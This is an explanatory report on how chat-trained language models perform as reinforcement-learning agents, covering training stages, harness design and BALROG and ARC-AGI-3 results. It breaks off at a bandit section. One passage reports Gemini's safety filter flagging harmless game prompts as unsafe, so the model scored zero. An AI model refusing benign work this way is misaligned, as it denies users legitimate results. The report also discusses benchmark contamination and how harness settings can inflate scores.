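# Chat-trained language models as reinforcement-learning agents: how they act without further training, and what fine-tuning changes

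## What a chat-trained model is, and three ways to act as an RL agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer in ways people like. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and has to find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. A chat model can serve as the agent if a program gives it a description of a situation, reads an action out of its reply and carries that action out. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists four roles that a language model can take in an RL system: information processor, reward designer, generator and decision-maker. This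 report is about the decision-maker, the only role in which the model itself acts.

### The training stages

Pretraining comes first. Developers collect trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to maximise

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\theta),$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th token, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can see and $\theta$ stands for the weights. This rewards giving a high probability to the token that actually came next. Whether the text was true, or helped anyone, does not enter into it. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain, the network always continues from the real text during this stage, even where its own guess was wrong. Its mistakes therefore never shape what it sees next, which is the opposite of the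 situation an agent faces.

The product is a base model, which is poor at conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to off-topic text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later training stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

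Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces the first part of that change. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token objective. The loss counts only the response tokens, so the model is trained to reproduce the example responses.

The next stage is training on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who first wrote demonstrations for SFT and then ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a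 single number, or score. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a preference for the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. An RL algorithm then changed the language model's weights to raise its responses' scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Labelers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, a base model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons.

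This last stage therefore rewards responses that get high scores from a model trained to imitate human raters. Developers now often add RL on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Many current products are also agent-trained, meaning that their training included RL on many-step tasks with tools or games.

### The vocabulary of RL in a small grid

In a simple example game, an agent moves around a room of four by four cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, a key lies in the top-left corner, and the exit is in the bottom-right corner. The exit opens only if the agent holds the key. Each move subtracts 0.05 points, and leaving through the exit adds 1 point. The game ends when the agent leaves or after 20 moves, whichever comes first.

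The *environment* is the program that runs this room. Its *state* is everything that determines what can happen next, here the agent's cell and whether it holds the key. An *observation* is the part of the state that the program shows the agent, which could be a full map or only the neighbouring cells. The *actions* are the moves up, down, left and right, and the *reward* is the number the program gives the agent after each move. An *episode* is one run from start to end, and a *trajectory* is its record of observations, actions and rewards. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards. An agent that fetches the key and then leaves needs nine moves and gets a return of 0.55. One that first walks to the exit, finds it locked and goes back for the key needs fifteen moves and gets 0.25. An agent that never picks up the key gets −1.

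A *policy* gives a probability to each action in each situation. The aim of RL is to find a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy produces, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; the figures for the room use $\gamma=1$. A policy that takes the nine-move route in 80% of episodes and the fifteen-move route in the rest has an expected return of 0.49.

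Policy-gradient methods raise the expected return by trial and error. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and compares each episode's return with a baseline, such as the batch average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make actions from episodes above the baseline more likely and actions from episodes below it less likely, in proportion to the difference. With a baseline of 0.49, the algorithm scales the update toward the short route's actions by 0.06 and the update away from the long route's actions by 0.24. If the short route's share then rises to 90%, the expected return rises to 0.52.

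Lambert shows that this works without knowledge of the environment's rules, because they do not depend on the model's weights and so drop out of the gradient. The algorithm can therefore learn from each episode's reward without a model of the environment. For a language model, the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so RL adjusts the same quantities that pretraining adjusted. The updates are noisy because, in the simplest version, every action in a good episode is reinforced equally, including those that contributed nothing, and it takes many episodes for the effects on those actions to cancel out.

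### One reply as a whole episode

RLHF fits this vocabulary, but only as a very simple case. The prompt is the state, the complete reply is the action, the reward model supplies the reward, and the episode ends after one reply. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, the standard term for an RL problem with a single choice. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe it as a degenerate decision process with $T=1$, so the sum in the objective has only one term and no action leads to a new situation in which the model must act.

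Suppose that people rated single moves in the room instead of whole episodes. A rater who overlooked the key would prefer "right" as the first move because it leads towards the exit, and training on such ratings would teach the model the slower route. The ratings would favour "up" only if the rater had thought about the key. One-step training can therefore pass on foresight that the raters already have, but it gives the model no chance to discover for itself that a move that looked good led to a worse result.

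The simplest way to train on conversations with many turns, according to *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), is to use the earlier dialogue as context and score only the last reply. The model then learns to answer well from a given point in the conversation, but not that asking a question three turns earlier would have led to a better point. The paper attributes language models' weak planning in long conversations to this practice. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (2024) mentions a practical reason for it, which is that developers generally cannot keep a human rater in the loop while a conversation unfolds.

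A single reply can also be modeled as a sequence of choices. In *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. On this view, a chat model has plenty of practice with delayed effects, since a careless opening can spoil the end of an answer. But the environment contributes almost nothing. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) defines the new state as the old text with the new token attached, so during the reply the model never receives an observation it did not write, such as that an exit is locked.

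Some researchers have trained on longer horizons. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) has raters compare entire conversations, to catch effects that appear only later. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation would continue after a reply and rewards the reply for its estimated long-term contribution. Task performance rose by an average of 18.5% over the baselines, and user satisfaction rose by 17.6% in a study with 201 people. Gains of that size suggest that models trained on next-turn rewards still had something to learn about steering a conversation, but they don't measure how much such models lack in a game.

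### Three senses of acting as an RL agent

The statement that a chat model "can act as an RL agent" can mean three things, and one of them may be true of a model when the others are not.

Acting as an RL agent may mean that the model has a good policy from the first step. Its weights are fixed and it has seen no earlier episodes of the game, but it still fetches the key before going to the exit. This is zero-shot performance, measured by the return of the first episode. It doesn't require learning, so some would not call it RL at all. Van Duijn and colleagues count learning from experience as the most important property of an agent.

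A second reading is that the policy improves in context. The weights still do not change, but the prompt now contains earlier attempts with their rewards, and the model acts better because of them. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write this as sampling the action from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t, C_t)$, where $S_t$ is the current state and $C_t$ is the accumulated context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) gives the version for a frozen language model, in which a rendering function turns each past trajectory and its reward into text, and the series of these texts becomes the context for the next episode. In the room, the prompt for the third episode might include two failures at the locked exit. Improvement in context appears as a change from early episodes to late ones, so a model that plays perfectly from the start cannot show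 it.

A network may improve in this way by inferring from the rewards which actions are better, or by copying the most successful earlier attempt. It may also recognise a game from its training data and play it as before, which Moeini and colleagues mention as a possible explanation for the narrow generalisation of early systems. Many of the networks in their survey had trained on the trajectories of RL agents, so their successes don't show what a network trained on ordinary text and human preferences will do.

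Finally, the claim may mean that the policy improves through weight updates, as in the policy-gradient method above. For a language model, this is RL fine-tuning. Success in this sense is the least surprising, because RL can train even a network that starts from random weights. An informative test has to measure how many episodes a chat model needs and how good it becomes, and compare it with another starting point, such as its own base model.

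### What one might expect beforehand

Judging from the training stages alone, a sceptic can argue that chat training shapes a model's social conduct, making it polite, clear, cautious and pleasant to read, and that none of this helps with a task such as finding a key. Descriptions of chat training give this view some support. van Duijn and colleagues describe preference tuning as the phase that makes a model behave in socially acceptable ways, and Lambert writes that it is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. *Dialogue Action Tokens* raises the further concern that one-step rewards teach a model to resemble humans superficially instead of interacting to reach a goal.

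The RL researcher Levine applies the argument to pretraining in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay from shortly after ChatGPT's release. He writes that a language model models people, or more literally the buttons they press on a keyboard. Its objective does not reward success at a task, so it favours the right answer to a mathematics problem only because people typed wrong answers less often. In his view, preference training does not fix this, because producing an output that satisfies a user is different from choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. His example was that ChatGPT gave compelling answers but almost never asked a clarifying question.

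Levine still thought that a good predictor of human behaviour could be a powerful component of an agent, provided that RL supplied the goal. He imagined a technical support system that learns from the records of several human experts. One calms angry customers but gets the diagnosis wrong, and another diagnoses well but is impatient. Imitation can at best copy the right expert for each case. An RL agent can learn that a calm customer is more likely to sit through a long repair, and combine the two skills to solve a case that neither expert solved. On Levine's view, then, a language model should play at a mediocre level without further training and improve greatly with RL.

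The reply to the sceptic is that a language model that predicts what people write also predicts people who were trying to achieve something. Text contains many examples, such as game walkthroughs, repair guides, annotated chess games and records of programmers hunting for a bug. Zhang and colleagues describe pretraining as behaviour cloning, the RL term for learning a policy by copying recorded behaviour. A policy copied from competent behaviour is competent wherever the records are good and the new situation resembles them. Keys and locked doors are common in text, so a model might well play the room correctly on its first attempt. It has less relevant text to draw on if the exit opens only after two visits to the same empty corner. Levine's point about mathematics still applies in that imitation gives a model competence where the writers had it, but no pressure to go beyond them.

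*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training on some tasks helps with others. The researchers grouped 62 existing text datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test a cluster, they tuned a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters on the other clusters, rewritten as instructions. A model tested on logical entailment, for example, had seen no entailment dataset during tuning. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Performance on held-out clusters generally rose as the researchers added training clusters. It fell substantially when they removed the instructions and trained on bare inputs and outputs, which suggests that the model had learned something about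 following instructions beyond the individual tasks.

This is evidence against the sceptic's strong view that tuning a model to respond well changes only its style. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar after preference training. InstructGPT could follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

But FLAN outperformed the pretrained model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which were phrased as completing a sentence. For models of 8 billion parameters and below, tuning made performance on unseen tasks worse, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity. That threshold was measured on 2021 models, and later training methods may have changed it. A larger difference from the room with the key is that each FLAN task called for one answer to one text. Wei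 and colleagues could therefore measure transfer between kinds of question, but not whether a model would choose its first move because of what it would make possible on the ninth.

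## Connecting a chat model to an environment, and how it scores without further training

A harness is the code that connects a chat model to an environment. It determines what the model reads before each move and how its reply becomes an action, and both can greatly change the same model's score.

### How a harness works

For *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) built a typical harness to test chat models on six existing RL games. The harness first sends the model the game's rules and a list of the available actions, each with a short description. It then describes the current state of the game in words. For games that normally appear as a picture, a program called a language wrapper writes this description, with phrases such as "a wall 5 steps ahead". According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the wrapper for the dungeon game NetHack describes the player's surroundings,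 inventory and condition. It also converts a command such as "north" into the code that the game expects.

The harness formats the interaction as a conversation, with rules and observations as user messages and the model's earlier actions as its own replies. Instruction tuning uses the same format, so it is familiar to the model even when the game is new. In BALROG's standard setting, the prompt keeps only the 16 most recent observations.

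The model then replies with an action, and the harness carries it out in the game. When the reply matches nothing on the list, the harness notifies the model that the action was invalid, performs a default action such as doing nothing or moving north, and records the error so that researchers can count these errors.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, the opening message to the model lists 17 valid actions. Four of them move the player, and others place a table or make a wood pickaxe, which requires wood and a nearby table. The action "Do" collects material, drinks from a lake or hits a creature, depending on what is in front of the player. The message also lists 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond, and sets the goal of completing them all. The first observation gives health, food, drink and energy as 9 out of 9 and reports an empty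 inventory. There is grass one step west, a tree three steps north-west and a cow three steps west, and the player is facing grass. In Paglieri and colleagues' example, the model replies "Move West", which brings the player closer to both the tree and the cow. The harness passes the move to the game and describes the new view in the next user message.

The agent in the game is therefore the model and the harness together. Its policy is

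$$\pi(a\mid h_t)=\sum_{y\,:\,g(y)=a}P_\theta\big(y\mid f(h_t)\big),$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, $f$ is the harness's rule for turning that history into a prompt, $y$ is a possible reply, and $g$ is the rule for turning a reply into an action. The probability of an action is the total probability of all the replies that the harness treats as that action. The model's weights $\theta$ affect only $P_\theta$, so a researcher who changes $f$ or $g$ gets a different policy from the same model.

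In the room with the key from the previous section, suppose the model's first reply is "up" with probability 60%, "right" with 10%, and "fetch the key" with 30%. The last reply is sensible but isn't on the list of actions. If the fallback action is "up", the agent makes the correct first move 90% of the time. If the fallback is to do nothing, the agent makes that move 60% of the time and wastes the turn 30% of the time. The choice of $f$ can matter even more, because the model cannot use an observation that the harness has deleted.

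### BALROG and the scores of 2024

The six games in BALROG range from one with tasks that take a few moves to one that people need years to master. All six generate new levels for each episode, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same layout in its training data.

| Environment | What the agent does | Approximate number of moves | Time for a person to master |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows short instructions in a grid of rooms, such as opening the yellow door | 10 | Seconds |
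| TextWorld | Explores a house and handles objects through typed commands | 100 | Minutes |
| Crafter | Gathers resources, makes tools and survives | 1,000 | Hours |
| Baba Is AI | Pushes word blocks that change the rules of a puzzle | 100 | Hours |
| MiniHack | Completes short tasks built with NetHack's rules | 100 | Hours |
| NetHack | Descends through a dungeon, fights monsters and manages supplies | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years |

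Every game is scored from 0 to 100, but the games award points differently. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, an agent scores 100 in an episode of BabyAI, MiniHack or Baba Is AI if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Crafter and TextWorld give partial credit for milestones and subtasks. Each model plays each task between 5 and 25 times, and its overall score is an average across the games.

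Paglieri and colleagues ran all the models zero-shot. They considered putting examples of human play in the prompt but judged the experiment too expensive, because a single game of NetHack can take more than 700,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 32.64%, followed by GPT-4o at 32.34%. Among Meta's open-weight Llama models, the average rose from 6.65% with 1 billion parameters to 27.88% with 70 billion.

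These averages combine moderate success at short tasks with almost complete failure at long ones. GPT-4o completed 77.6% of its BabyAI episodes. In Crafter it reached 33.1%, or about seven of the 22 achievements. No model solved MiniHack's multi-stage quests or its Boxoban puzzles, in which a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. These results were partly due to poor exploration and the models' failure to use what they knew about the games, both of which the next section discusses.

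Google's Gemini models completed no TextWorld tasks because Google's own interface flagged the prompts as unsafe, although they contained nothing dangerous. Their score of zero therefore doesn't reflect how well they can play. When a commercial chat product is tested as an agent, its safety filter can affect the result as well as the model.

NetHack's own score is a poor measure of progress because players can win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. The researchers instead used records of human games to calculate how often players who reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win. An agent's score is the higher of the percentages for the dungeon level and the experience level it reached. A score of 20% means that the agent reached a point from which about one in five human players won, not that it completed a fifth of the game or had a 20%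 chance of winning.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, came first on NetHack with an average of 1.57%. Gemini 1.5 Pro with images played the best single game, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. BALROG gives Gemini's average over five games as 0.48%, with a standard error of the same size. This can only happen if four games scored 0, so the fifth must have scored about 2.4%.

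That figure allows a rough comparison with more recent results. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best NetHack game on BALROG's leaderboard reached 20.61%. This was the best of five independent games by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it should be compared with the 2.4% rather than with o1-preview's average. The best games of 2026 got much further than those of 2024 but still ended long before a win.

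Harnesses can raise the NetHack score as well. Glyphbox, which gives a model commands for finding paths and exploring automatically, reached 12.56% in the best of 37 games with GPT-5.2. Fox and colleagues let GPT-5.6 work as a coding agent, writing and running programs between moves, and gave it a searchable log of the whole game. Its best first game reached 25.66%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's best under the standard harness. Fox and colleagues also tested whether the log helped over several games in a row, which a later section on learning from experience covers.

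BALROG also tested the models with images, and several played worse when they received an image in addition to the text, even though many of the games were originally visual. On BabyAI, GPT-4o fell from 77.6% to 62% and Llama 3.2 11B from 50% to 18%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 82%. Paglieri and colleagues suspected that the games' simple tiles looked too unlike the photographs that most models had trained on. They redrew Crafter in three dimensions with Minecraft's graphics, which are common on the web, but the models did no better. They suggest that Claude's improvement came from its training on computer use, in which a model has to act on what it sees on a screen.

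### Games without instructions

NetHack is old and popular, so a model can draw on a large amount of writing about it. The ARC Prize Foundation built a benchmark of new games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for which such writing is of little use. Of its 135 short games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models through their online interfaces, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition.

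Each game displays a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player can take as long as needed to think. Nothing explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they avoided similarities with existing games. They relied only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide and that some pursue goals.

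Fox and colleagues describe one of the public games, in which the player can "rewind" to create a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. To solve it, the player walks to a switch, rewinds, and goes through a door while the ghost holds the switch down. The player has to discover the ghost, work out that it is useful, and then plan one run to set up the next. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine earlier mechanics.

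Ten members of the public tried each game without preparation, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Humans can solve 100% of the environments in this sense, but a typical person may not be able to finish a given game.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. For a level $l$ the score is

$$S_l=\min\left\{\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2},\,1.15\right\},$$

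where $a_l$ is the number of actions the model took and $h_l$ is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count. The score for a game with $n$ levels is a weighted average,

$$E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},$$

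in which later levels count for more and unfinished levels count as zero. There is also a cap, which prevents very fast play on some levels from making up for others that the model never finished.

Suppose the human baseline is ten actions on each of six levels. A model completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is $(1+0.5+0.1875)/21$, or about 8%. A model can therefore get a low score even after completing half the levels.

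The scores at launch in March 2026 were too low for that explanation to account for much. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If all the games had six levels, a model that completed only the introductory level of each at the human pace would have scored 4.8%, and the best models of that month mostly failed to get that far.

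The official harness gives the model very little help. Its instructions explain that the model is playing a game, that the goal is to win, that the harness will carry out the last action in each reply, and that the whole reply will remain visible on the next turn. The harness provides no tools or strategy advice. The model also doesn't see its score, so it must infer success from the level number and changes in the grid.

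Scores stayed low in the spring, at 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### The same model with a better memory

GPT-5.6 Sol's result surprised its developer, since the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders trace much of the problem to the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies, but the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action and kept only the visible reply. The model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest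 messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early discoveries in long games.

Bigio and Sanders changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next, and compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the grid from scratch. Bigio and Sanders estimated from the official records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

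OpenAI changed $f$ but not $\theta$. The experiment shows that the official score underestimated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with its ordinary memory. It doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI published only the combined result. Both scores in the experiment are for the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones, so the 38.3% isn't comparable with the official 7.78%.

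The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize objected, replying that its official scores come from a standardised approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons between models are fair. If each company chooses its own settings, a difference between two scores may reflect the settings instead of the models.

The foundation also distrusted harnesses because people who know the games can build their own insights into the code, and the score then partly measures those people. In an early test, it hired researchers to develop general harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the remaining games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that models could read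 the grid well enough, but that success with a tailored harness did not carry over reliably to new games.

Later harnesses succeeded more broadly, and some contained hardly any advice about the games. Fox and colleagues at Duke recorded every observation and action in a file and let the model search it with ordinary programming tools. In trials of up to 500 actions per public game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% as a coding agent without the log and 41.2% with it. The score varied with the model's access to the log, from 23.1% when it could only read the log to 27.2% with text search and 38.3% with the ability to run Python. In one maze game, the model wrote a simulation of the rules in Python and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It completed the game perfectly in all five trials, compared with an average score of 34.2% without the log.

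In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues required the model to build such simulations. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and use the program to plan. It reached 99% with two Claude models, though the researchers reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result.

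Scores from these systems measure something different from the official test. A model that writes and runs a search program is still acting in the environment, but the program helps choose the moves, and the human testers had no such tool. Retained reasoning is a milder change. It adds no strategy or knowledge of the games, and it lets the model remember what it was just thinking, as people naturally do. ARC Prize's argument about fair comparison still applies to retained reasoning, but its argument about building in human insight does not.

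ARC Prize eventually decided to report both conditions. Its Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for all companies, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, such as preserved reasoning and compaction. Scores under the two harnesses differed very widely for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores on the semi-private games.

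| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the result with the adapter, but changed it by up to 45 percentage points under the Standard harness. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra could work out nearly all the games, and that much of its remaining difficulty under the Standard harness was in recovering or recording what it had already worked out. The gain in the bottom row is puzzling, because a model that does no private reasoning has none to retain. Either the setting does not switch reasoning off completely, or most of that gain comes from compaction and other differences in how the two harnesses handle the conversation.

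GPT-6 Astra handled the Standard harness by writing unusually dense notes on positions, controls and plans. It made up an abbreviated notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This model did not fit ARC Prize's expectation that AI systems would need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

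Later scores show the same gap between conditions. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% in November depended on a provider adapter. Its standard score was 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 under the Standard harness, which puts it ahead of Astra in that condition. ARC Prize's results list has 97.72% for the same model but doesn't name the harness. That score is so far above 79% that it probably comes from an adapter.

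| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.72% (harness not labelled) |

Even with the stricter harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in about eight months. An off-the-shelf model of late 2026 can find out how an unfamiliar game works and play it well without any change to its weights. The games are still a limited kind of environment, because their rules are deterministic and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize gives this as a reason not to treat the result as proof of general intelligence.

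Some of this zero-shot success involves learning during the game, because a model that completes the sixth level has usually learned the rules on the first five.

### What an off-the-shelf score measures

The models that achieved these scores had been through more than chat training, so the scores do not show that chat training produces good RL agents. In OpenAI's explanation of its experiment, Bigio and Sanders write that OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before replies and tool calls, to keep that reasoning as the conversation continues, and to carry on from a summary when it grows too long. Tool calls are actions, and their results are observations that the model did not write. GPT-5.6 Sol had therefore practised long sequences of acting and observing before its first ARC-AGI-3 game, and the two settings that tripled its score restored the conditions it had practised under.

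More than one company trains models this way. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says that current reasoning models do well in a domain when the base model knows enough about it and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct, which developers can use in training. It cites programming environments for coding agents as an example of how expensive this has become. The problem dates back to 2024, since Paglieri and colleagues partly attribute Claude 3.5 Sonnet's good results with images to training on computer use. When a model with this background plays a game well, its skill may come from pretraining, chat tuning or RL on other many-step tasks, and the score alone cannot separate them.

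A model may also have practised on material that closely resembles the test. The foundation found a sign of this with its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it once. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers. In its reasoning on these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This matches the benchmark's own code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark, so the training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. The foundation also describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning.

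Developers could do the same with interactive games. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes it hard to memorise solutions, but a model can still practise pressing unknown keys, watching a grid change and guessing the goal. GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after the public games, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of the models they tested were also released after the benchmark. The rise since March could therefore reflect better general ability, more practice at this type of task, or both, though none of this shows that a developer trained on lookalike games.

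The results list contains some evidence that models that answer well do not necessarily act well. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Both models can infer a hidden rule from a few examples and answer correctly in one reply, but they did very badly when they had to find the examples themselves by acting. The comparison is imperfect because the list does not label the harness and the efficiency formula heavily penalizes slow progress. Still, Inkling's gap of almost 80 points is hard to explain by scoring alone, and it fits the earlier concern that practice at single replies does not teach a model everything it needs to act.

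The Llama instruct models in BALROG are more useful than the record-holders of 2026 for studying chat tuning with less agent training mixed in, because they date from 2024, before training on long tool-using tasks had become so prominent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 completed 73.2% of BabyAI episodes and averaged 0.35% on NetHack. Meta had tuned this model mainly to follow instructions and converse. It could find its way around a few rooms and carry out an errand, but it got almost nowhere in a game that lasts for thousands of moves. Paglieri and colleagues did not run the corresponding base models, so their results don't show how much of the success in BabyAI came from the tuning and how much from pretraining.

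## Why chat models explore too little and ignore what they know

Paglieri and colleagues attributed many of BALROG's low scores to two habits. Models explored too little, and they acted against their own knowledge. For example, they ate rotten food in NetHack although they could explain that it was dangerous. These habits are hard to separate from many other weaknesses in a game as large as NetHack, so researchers have also studied them in one of the smallest problems in RL, where they can count each mistake.

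### The multi-armed bandit

The multi-armed bandit is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. An agent faces $K$ buttons, which researchers call arms, and has $T$ presses. Each press of arm $a$ gives a random reward with a fixed average $\mu_a$, which the agent doesn't know. It sees that reward but learns nothing about the other arms. Pressing one arm never changes the rewards from another, so the agent only has to divide its presses between exploration, which means trying arms to learn about their rewards, and exploitation, which means pressing the arm that looks best so far.

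The usual measure of failure is regret, the average reward that an agent gives up compared with pressing the best arm every time:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm pressed at step $t$. Suppose the best of five arms pays 1 point 60% of the time and the other four pay 1 point 40% of the time. Each press of a wrong arm adds 0.2 to the regret. An agent that presses at random for 100 steps has an expected regret of 16, and one that settles on a wrong arm from the start has a regret of 20.

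A greedy algorithm tries each arm once and from then on presses the arm with the highest average reward so far. If the best arm gives no reward on its first press and another arm does, the best arm's average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0, so the algorithm never presses the best arm again. With these five arms, that happens in about 35% of runs.

The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) avoids this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. At each step it presses the arm with the highest value of

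$$\hat\mu_t(a)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu_t(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An untried arm has an infinite value, so UCB tries every arm at least once. It also returns to neglected arms, because their bonus grows slowly with time. Thompson sampling, another standard method, picks each arm with the current probability that it is the best one.

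### GPT-4 at the buttons

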